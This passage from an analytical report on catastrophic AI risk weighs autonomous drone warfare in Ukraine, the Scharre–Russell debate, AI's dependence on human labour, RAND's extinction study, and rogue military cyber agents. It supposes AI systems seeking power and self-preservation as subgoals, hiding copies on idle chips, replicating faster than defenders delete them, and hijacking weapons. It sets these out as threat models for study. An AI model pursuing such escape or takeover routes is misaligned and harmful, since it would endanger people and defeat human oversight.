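In the second arrangement, a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch, so the drone can hit its target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that did this in November 2025 and struck what was probably a Russian tank. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both armies now do it routinely, and Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that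 successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry says a human decides to use the technology. These drones aren't autonomous weapons under the definition used here either, because a person has selected the target.

Fully autonomous target selection is rare. Salon says Russia reportedly fielded a drone capable of it, the V2U, in early 2025. The V2Us that Ukrainians recovered late that year no longer had the communications equipment an operator might have used to control them. Choussat, however, calls the V2U semi-autonomous, so specialists disagree about how autonomous it is.

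The clearest case so far is from 6 July 2026, when Russian operators sent about six small winged drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. The drones had no radio link to the operators. Software on one drone selected a target, most likely the propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians. An analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times, which draws on a New York Times investigation, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

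*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI, in the drone's wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read which objects the drone had been trained to attack. This evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from one side in the war. A Norwegian account, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), also attributes the conclusion to the Ukrainian military and its investigators.

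How much the machine decided is also debatable. Salon treats the strike as a less complete form of autonomy than the V2U's, because people chose the petrol station as the target area and the software chose only the final aim point. The drone still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody picked the object it attacked, but choosing a tank at a petrol station is very different from searching a city for people of a certain age.

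Drones cause most of the casualties in this war. Commanders quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, which appeared by November 2025, put the share at up to 70 to 80%. Choussat gave 80% in July 2026, without a source. Neither number is an official count, and both cover drones of every kind, most of them with human pilots. The numbers show that cheap flying explosives kill very effectively, but they don't measure how many people autonomous weapons have killed, which is probably a very small share of the total.

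The AI that officers use to choose targets is decision support, not an autonomous weapon. It sifts surveillance data and suggests what to strike, and people then give the order. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* says that an AI-enabled system helped the Israeli military identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. The charity also suggests, without giving details, that reliance on AI may have made US decisions in the 2026 conflict with Iran dangerously fast. If so, that would be a serious objection to using AI in war, but it wouldn't be evidence about weapons that select their own targets, because people ordered the strikes.

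Full autonomy is rare in Ukraine, but that is only limited reassurance about attacks on civilians. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a Ukrainian specialist who expects operators to remain necessary for years, partly because a drone that makes an error on a long flight could attack its own side or civilians. That risk gives an army good reason to keep its pilots, but not an attacker who wants to kill civilians. Choussat therefore argues that a massacre needs much less autonomy than a battle, since a battlefield drone has to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy and find the weak points of an armoured vehicle, while a drone meant for a massacre only has to recognise a human being.

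### Scharre against Russell

The best-known argument on this subject took place in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A month after the film *Slaughterbots* came out, Paul Scharre attacked it in an article there. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He granted that killer drones in the hands of terrorists would be terrible, but called the film's version of the future science fiction. The article's opening appears in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works.

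Scharre, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), argued that the film of that name depends on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

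Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Tegmark also wrote that a misaligned AI needs only an internet connection, so he evidently saw no need to choose between the two dangers. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces long passages of their reply. Some of the dispute has since been settled.

**Mass production.** Russell and his co-authors noted that factories were already making the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and that the US Air Force had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets in 2016. The Perdix drones were unarmed, and the Switchblade needed a radio link. But Russell and his co-authors wrote that production would "ramp up dramatically" once one operator could launch thousands of drones.

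Drone production did rise dramatically, though for a different reason. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, most of them flown by people. According to Salon, only a small percentage have autonomous functions. So Russell's side was right that small armed drones would become cheap and extremely numerous, but wrong to think that autonomy had to come first. Scharre can still say that no government is known to have built them for killing whole populations. But that reflects what governments want, and a factory that makes a million drones for the front could make as many for mass killing.

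**Countermeasures.** Scharre wrote that chicken wire would stop the film's drones, and that the US government was developing ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack or net small drones. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence. The reply compared the problem of stopping drones with that of stopping bombers in the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective.

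Scharre has so far been closer to right on this point, at least on the battlefield. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2019), he predicted that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew, and they have. If 75% of some drone types now fail to reach their targets, that is about 50 times the success rate quoted for defenders in the Blitz, though defenders may not have caused all of those failures. Ukrainians have hung miles of netting over roads, and even chicken wire now seems a plausible defense.

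Autonomy would weaken jamming, though, which has been the most important defence. Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot or its satellite navigation, so it doesn't work on a drone that uses neither. The drones sent to Zaporizhzhia carried no antennas for reaching an operator. Defenders would then have to rely on nets, guns, interceptor drones and microwave weapons, all of which need to be near the target when the attack comes. An army can protect a road it knows the enemy watches, but protecting every street, school and balcony in a city is much harder because nobody knows which one the attacker will choose. In Lawfare, the security researcher Weaver called defending cities against small drones a hard research problem, and noted that governments can't spread secret systems around a city or put them in the backs of police cars.

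Russell told Popular Science, in *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, that he expected people to come up with countermeasures. He doubted that any would work against swarms of millions, and nobody has tested whether they would.

Scharre thought governments could keep advanced weapons from terrorists, but he conceded that nothing could stop somebody from turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than an AK-47. They noted that Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, enough to buy millions of these drones if a black market existed. A group that could never raise an army of tens of thousands could then attack on that scale.

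The parts have become easy to get. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage sells from $249, and its makers intend it for students and start-ups. Armed groups have also used drones well outside Ukraine. Maas and colleagues mention effective attacks on oil pipelines and airports in the Yemen conflict. But nothing like the film's mass killing of students has happened. Even an autonomous assassination, which needs only one drone, had not occurred by January 2025, when the forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question about one as "no", according to Founders Pledge.

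One likely reason is that small attacks don't need autonomy. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are more effective. A large attack needs autonomy, but it also needs money, workshops, skilled people and months of secrecy. A reader made a similar objection in reply to *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post of Choussat's argument on the forum LessWrong, arguing that few violent groups have ever matched the skills of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

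Scharre has been right about terrorists so far, but the lack of attacks up to 2026 is weak evidence about 2035. Founders Pledge reports that Metaculus forecasters see a 75% chance that autonomous drones will have killed more than 50 people outside military conflict by 2035. That would be appalling, but a death toll of 50 is about 20,000 times smaller than that of a catastrophe as defined here.

### War faster than people can follow

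Scharre thought the film was fanciful, but he takes another danger of autonomous weapons very seriously. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he fears that they could start a "flash war", much as trading programs can cause a flash crash on the stock market. Those programs react to one another within milliseconds and sometimes drive prices down before anyone can step in.

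Suppose one country's drones patrol close to another's, and both sides have set their weapons to return fire. A sensor misidentifies a harmless movement as an attack, and one drone fires. The other side's drones fire back, as programmed. This attack is real, so the first side's remaining weapons fire too. The two countries could then be at war before either government has decided to fight, even though every machine followed its instructions.

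Stock exchanges deal with this through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. This works because every trader has to go through the exchange. Two armies have no such intermediary, and as Scharre says, there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Each side also has a reason to keep its weapons on automatic, because the slower side may lose. Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the US should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster.

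A human soldier can follow a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war". Scharre doubts that a machine would understand the consequences of its actions as a soldier would, and he thinks that more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous.

Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s, and US Patriot missile batteries, which also have automated modes, hit friendly forces in 2003. Those accidents involved a few missiles, and people stopped them from spreading. Scharre expects the larger danger to develop over several decades, because it would require many networked weapons on both sides. He noted that people remotely control most of the drones in Ukraine and the drones do not really cooperate with one another.

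A flash war between drones would also be unlikely to kill a million people by itself. The drones would mostly destroy each other, and they would eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. It would become a catastrophe if it led to the use of nuclear weapons, or if the two countries continued the war their drones had started. Other weapons would then do most of the killing. The risk of a flash war is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge of escalation, but it is weaker support for the claim that autonomous weapons by themselves rival an extinction-level danger.

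### Could these weapons alone kill a million people?

Maas and colleagues assessed how much harm autonomous weapons could do on their own. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They concluded that most, if not all, near-term autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one alone. They thought combining military AI with nuclear weapons was considerably more dangerous.

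They considered cost first, using an estimate by Aguirre. Suppose that a micro-drone costs $100, that half of them succeed, and that delivery doubles the bill. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost

200,000 × $100 × 2 = $40 million,

or $400 per death. A million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. For comparison, Maas and colleagues give about $4.9 million for a US nuclear gravity bomb and $42 million for a bomber that can carry 20 of them, which comes to $7 million per bomb. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, the cost would be $70 per death. They concluded that drones would probably be a less efficient way of killing people than existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so.

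Actual costs have since come fairly close to Aguirre's guess. Founders Pledge puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000, and soldiers are harder to kill than civilians because they hide, move and shoot back. At that price, a million deaths would cost $1 billion, which many governments could afford. The comparison with nuclear weapons also matters less than it seems, because most governments can't get a nuclear weapon at any price. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that drones might be easier to obtain.

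Their second reason, limited supply, is now out of date. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but Russia and Ukraine have since deployed millions of drones. The forecast presumably covered larger and more expensive aircraft, which made it a poor measure of how many drones factories could produce. Maas and colleagues did acknowledge that motivated states might greatly increase production. Two million devices, or even the eight million in the illustrative case above, now seem within reach for an industrial country at war.

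Delivery is now the better reason to doubt the figure of a million. According to Choussat, a small drone with an explosive payload usually flies for about 15 minutes, so somebody has to bring it close to its victims. He imagines larger aircraft, missiles or shipping containers that would each release between hundreds and tens of thousands of drones. At 10,000 per carrier, two million drones would need 200 carriers, and eight million would need 800. Spies and satellites would have a fair chance of noticing a military campaign that large, and the victim's allies might respond with nuclear weapons. Russell's container of a million drones would make delivery far easier, but nobody has built a drone small enough for it.

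The conclusion of Maas and colleagues therefore still seems right for attacks by one country on others over the next several years, even though one of their main reasons no longer holds. They said the conclusion could change with political, economic or technological conditions, and they listed exceptions to study further. One was drones that spread chemical or biological agents, because the agent would cause most of the deaths.

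Another exception, mass repression or genocide by a state, deserves more weight than their brief mention gives it. A government that already controls a territory doesn't need to smuggle drones across a border or get past an enemy's defences, and it can carry out the killing over months. Governments have killed millions without autonomous weapons, but they needed many people to do the shooting and guarding, and some of those people refused, warned the victims or later gave evidence. Autonomous weapons would let a ruler do without most of those people. If a million people died this way inside one country, it would be a catastrophe as defined here, but not under the definition Maas and colleagues used, because the deaths would not be spread over several regions of the world.

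## The case that software alone cannot cause a catastrophe

A government that kills with autonomous weapons already has factories, power stations and people who follow its orders. A misaligned AI would start without any of these, and sceptics think this protects humanity much better than takeover scenarios suggest. An AI runs on machines that people build and repair, so if it killed those people, it would soon stop running. Some also argue that a machine would have no drive to dominate anyone.

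### What an AI needs people for

Ajeya Cotra, who worries about AI takeover, has given the clearest account of this dependence. Cotra wrote the "biological anchors" report that supplied Karnofsky's inputs, and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a January 2026 blog post, she defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. To keep running, it would have to maintain the power grid, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra wrote that if AIs killed everyone before they could do all this, "they would be taking themselves down with us".

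Nobody has counted the people AI now depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, agreed. Lee pointed out that these people are spread across the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile and robots can do 99% of the work there, someone still has to be at that mine to do the rest.

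Many of these workers also know things that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI to do such profitable jobs. A generally capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. It would survive this way only if the existing chips and power supply lasted until it had learned.

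A more serious reply is that an AI could keep people working. Lee himself described a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. He thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

An AI might not need the workers to know they are helping it. Tens of millions of people already keep AI running by doing ordinary paid jobs, and an electrician at a power station doesn't ask which computers use the electricity. They have power over an AI only if they realise something is wrong and enough of them stop working. This protection weakens as automation spreads. Cotra noted that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

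### Robots and factories in 2026

How long AI will need people depends largely on robots. Cotra says manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She and Lee agree that these robots aren't very useful yet, but disagree about why.

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their software, which she expects to improve quickly. She said Google DeepMind had recently shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard because it requires exactly the right force. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely.

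He is even more concerned about durability. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots a year. If each robot lasts ten years, 100,000 can be at work at once. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week and the robot can't be repaired on the spot, only about 190 can be at work at once (10,000 ÷ 52). The number of robots sold is therefore a poor measure of how many workers they could replace.

Factory automation is further along than humanoid robots, but factories still need people. Cotra said some are almost fully automated, except that someone has to pick things up and put them down. Lee said a machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and can do 90% of a task if a person brings it the parts. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Such a factory would stop without people, even if it looked nearly independent of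 them. Cotra wants someone to map how much of the work in chip factories, power stations and the rest of the supply chain is already automated.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year after about 13 years. Lee would accept that growth rate for a robot that works, but he thinks a good enough one doesn't exist yet. He thinks getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

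Past experience favours Lee. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has since grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars also took years to get from handling 99% of situations to working reliably. But Cotra envisions another route, in which very intelligent AIs direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If that worked, the slow progress of robot hands would matter much less. This is speculative, and Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

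An AI wouldn't have to build the robots itself. RAND, a US research organisation, warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings and thinks existing security practices could reduce the risk if people apply them properly. But companies will buy robots because they are useful, so AI's dependence on people for physical work could end without any AI planning it.

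### Turning money into an army

An AI would also struggle to turn money into military power because it would depend on people. In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee considered Karnofsky's scenario and argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers couldn't simply start building killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would probably guess what they were making, and some would tell the government.

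A deserted Pacific island would first need a port and an airport, which might take years to build, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce plenty of light weapons, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

This argument is more convincing against an AI raising its own army in secret than against one that takes over things people have already built. One reader observed that Amazon warehouse workers pack whatever the software lists, so a rogue AI controlling it could send goods anywhere. Lee couldn't see how anyone could use that to rule the world. He accepted that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of weapons and other key infrastructure and it turned against them, and his answer was to avoid giving it that control.

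Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they separate intelligence into capability, which is roughly skill, and power, which is the ability to change the world. They use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons, for example, had plenty of capability but very little power.

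In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion essay of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. Because an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, they don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence. Institutions change slowly even when the benefits are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control an AI without giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

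They qualify this claim by writing that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external and by describing their view as partly a prescription. A company can remove such a limit in an afternoon by widening an AI agent's permissions. The argument shows that an AI has to get its power from somewhere, but not that people will withhold it.

Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

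*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

The formula's first term stands for AI systems' ability to do things that matter, and the second for people's combined ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. The gap between them widens when the first grows faster. Nobody has units for either term, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. The formula is still a useful reminder that if companies connect enough limited systems to important decisions, control can become inadequate before any AI surpasses people at everything.

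Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, most of the helpers in the takeover scenarios, such as a courier paid a fair price to deliver an ordinary-looking parcel, wouldn't think they were acting against their interests.

### Time that thinking cannot save

Even the superhuman AI in Yudkowsky's scenario had to wait for laboratories and couriers. In another discussion on Understanding AI, Lee similarly argued that a million AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could certainly design a new rocket, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

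Suppose a project normally takes ten years, with six years of thinking and four of building and testing that can't overlap. If an AI thinks *s* times faster, the total is

6/*s* + 4 years.

At *s* = 100 this comes to 4.06 years, so thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only about 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking can't bring the total below four years. If the AI also halved the physical work by choosing its tests more cleverly, the project would take 2.06 years.

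The argument that software alone cannot cause a catastrophe doesn't seem to depend on doubts about AI's intelligence. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin withdrew her earlier claim that machine learning lacked something essential to intelligence, and she now expects the industry to create full minds sooner or later. But she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

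Four years is a long time to investigate a project, but the delay protects people only if someone notices what is happening and acts.

### Would a machine want power?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that an AI would not try to take over. They said people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

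Zador and LeCun thought that the urge to dominate was more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence, and they supported this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent but mostly live alone.

Critics usually accept nearly all of this, but reply that an AI needn't enjoy power or fear death to seek power and survival if these would help it reach some other goal. A system told to make as much money as possible, for example, would benefit from more computing power and from preventing anyone from switching it off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant material resources. This is among the most common arguments that AI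 could cause human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found 14 versions, from 12 speakers, of the argument that misaligned superintelligence could lead to extinction, in which systems often develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

The reply shows that a system could seek power without an evolved instinct, but not that every capable system would. A system that has to translate one document gains almost nothing from owning a data centre, and trying to take one would probably get it shut down. The danger is greater when systems have open-ended goals or can plan over long periods. Whether real systems seek power as a subgoal has to be tested by experiment rather than inferred from elephants.

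An AI's dependence on people gives it a reason to spare them only if it cares whether it survives. Sceptics therefore can't cite that dependence as a safeguard while also claiming that the same system has no survival instinct. An AI could also destroy its own power supply if it badly misjudged the effects of its actions.

Zador and LeCun clearly considered autonomous weapons a more realistic danger than a misaligned AI. They wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command.

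### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND asked the narrower question of whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by considering three kinds of disaster. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if some people survived and could rebuild.

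Vermeer and his colleagues supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably still leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99995%. The team still judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach in some other way.

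An AI that tried to kill everyone through geoengineering would need more than ordinary climate change, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, but producing it would still take a huge industry, which the AI would have to hide from international monitoring.

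The team identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed, so that it could kill the survivors

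Vermeer called extinction immensely hard to bring about, but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He also thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that AI can't cause extinction. It also gives no probability, and its three scenarios can't cover technologies nobody has thought of yet.

The requirement of a deliberate objective is the most questionable of RAND's four. Cotra mentions that a self-sufficient AI industry might have to adapt to heating or pollution it had caused. Such an industry could kill people as a side effect, much as people have destroyed the habitats of animals they had nothing against. This could happen only after AI no longer needed people, which supports RAND's other three requirements.

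Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study looks for a single disaster, even though an AI that had already taken control would not need to act quickly. It could turn some people against others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext. The objection is fair if the AI has lasting control over everyone, because isolated survivors would then have nowhere to hide. But it assumes the AI has already gained that control, which is the step sceptics doubt most.

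### Mass death, extinction and permanent loss of control

The sceptical case is weakest on mass death short of extinction. RAND set aside disasters that leave survivors, though its nuclear scenario would kill far more than a million people. According to The Sociable, the report found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. An AI's dependence on human workers wouldn't prevent a million deaths, because that is one in 8,000 of the world's population, and enough workers would survive to keep the power stations running. Whether an AI could kill that many people depends on the equipment and materials it could reach.

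The case that software alone cannot cause human extinction in the next few years is strong. Machines still depend on tens of millions of people whom no known AI can replace, and hunting down the last isolated communities would take physical equipment that kept working long after society had collapsed. An AI indifferent to its own survival might attack anyway, but it would probably stop running before it could finish. Dependence on people could end if robots learn to maintain the whole supply chain, which Cotra expects much sooner than Lee does.

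A loss of control doesn't require anyone to die. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats it as an emergency in its own right, and lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs. It says experts have no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for essential physical work.

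Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour. This dependence has never been enough to prevent tyranny, but it has often helped to end it, when workers went on strike or soldiers refused to shoot. As long as people maintain the power stations and chips that an AI runs on, they would have a similar chance of stopping it, provided they knew what it was doing and could organise without its help.

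## The case that the two dangers combine

Timothy B. Lee's warning against putting AI in charge of weapons suggests that misaligned AI and autonomous weapons could each make the other worse, so nobody has to choose between the two dangers. A government could build an AI agent as a weapon against computer networks and then lose control of it. A misaligned AI could break into other people's drones or robots. Or an army could give a general AI model authority over weapons because its officers decide too slowly.

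How plausible these scenarios are depends on whether real weapons have a network connection, whether many of them run the same software, and whether a person still has to release them.

### Weapons made of software

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that two groups of experts have overlooked the danger of AI agents that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks for a state, without human direction. Such an agent would be an autonomous weapon with network access by design. Dubber and Lazar say that people who worry about losing control of AI rarely explain how a system would turn bad goals into large-scale damage, while people who study the ethics of military AI concentrate on physical weapons.

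People who argue that the two dangers combine consider a single rogue weapon closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe, because a physical weapon depends on supplies. If an army lost control of an armed robot, the robot would still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and it would soon run out of supplies. Software, by contrast, needs no ammunition and can copy itself.

The comparison is fair for one machine, but less so for a fleet. If 50,000 drones run the same software, one fault could affect them all, and each could strike once before supplies mattered. Even so, a fleet can't make more drones, and a simple model shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that each copy of a rogue agent sets up *r* new copies a day on average, and that defenders then delete a share *d* of all the copies. Every day the number of copies is multiplied by

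(1 + *r*)(1 − *d*),

so it grows as long as *d* is less than *r*/(1 + *r*). Take *r* = 0.1, which means that ten copies produce one more each day. Defenders must then delete more than 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the copies daily. If they manage only 5%, 100 copies become about 8,200 after 100 days. If they manage 15%, the 100 copies shrink to one in about ten weeks. For a drone fleet *r* is zero, so any losses at all will eventually use it up.

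Dubber and Lazar think states have two reasons to build these agents and aim them at infrastructure. First, threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. Second, an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the network. This might appeal to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Governments have already considered something similar. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) mentions MonsterMind, a US system revealed by a leak in 2014. It was meant to block cyberattacks automatically and might later have struck back without human involvement. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using such agents before testing them properly.

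This account avoids a weak point in the usual argument about misaligned AI, which is explaining why the agent would come to harm people. Here, its makers would have built it to shut off people's power and water, so it would only have to misjudge whom to attack or when to stop.

The dead hand is less convincing. A deterrent works only if enemies know about it, but an agent that breaks into computers relies on flaws that defenders haven't found. In discussing arms control, Dubber and Lazar themselves point out that revealing such flaws makes them useless. So a state could announce a dead hand, but it couldn't demonstrate one without weakening it.

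### From a feasible weapon to a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar say there is no public evidence that anyone has used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They argue that existing AI tools can already do nearly every part of an attack separately and mainly need to be combined. The missing part, deciding what to do inside a network and reliably pursuing the goal, is the hardest. They concede that in 2025 such an agent was possible in principle but did not yet exist. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

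A working weapon must also survive defenders' efforts to find it. Dubber and Lazar accept that a lone model in one data centre is as fragile as a single drone. But they imagine an agent that spreads parts of itself over machines in many countries, keeps spare copies of each part, and repairs itself when defenders delete some. They admit that slow connections between the machines would hurt its performance, but expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

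They answer two objections about survival, and the answers don't fit together well. The first objection is that autonomous software is too fragile. They reply that the 2017 computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage even though neither could adapt. The second is that an AI model is too big to move unnoticed. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed.

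But the worms were only a few hundred kilobytes each and ran on ordinary office computers. A 500-gigabyte model is a million times larger than a 500-kilobyte worm, and it needs powerful chips to run at a useful speed. Dubber and Lazar suggest that full copies could hide on idle AI chips and neglected cryptocurrency farms, with tiny programs waiting elsewhere to fetch them. Those programs couldn't plan anything, so defenders would mainly have to search the places with suitable chips, which are far fewer than the billions of vulnerable devices Dubber and Lazar mention. The agent's chances would improve if developers made capable models much smaller.

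Software depends on outside supplies too, because it needs electricity. An agent that blacked out a whole region would shut down its own copies there once the backup generators ran out of fuel. It could avoid this by attacking one country from machines in another, but it could not black out the whole world and keep running.

The last step, from damage to catastrophe, has the least support. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe so that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is at the lower end. It killed more than 200,000 people, well short of the million deaths this report uses as its threshold. The $14 billion is a financial figure, and they don't estimate how many people would die if an agent kept attacking power and water supplies for months. They make a good case that a state could lose control of an expensive and very persistent weapon. Whether it could kill a million people depends on how long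 the services stayed off and how well people could manage without them.

Network access is decisive in this scenario because it gives the agent targets, places to hide and a way to copy itself. The military gives the agent its hostile purpose.

### Taking over machines that already exist

An AI could also gain physical force by hijacking autonomous weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes misuse "by AIs themselves" among the dangers of these weapons. In 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* had warned that hackers could do more harm if they hijacked AI weapons. It called the weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophe but did not describe how a hijacking would proceed.

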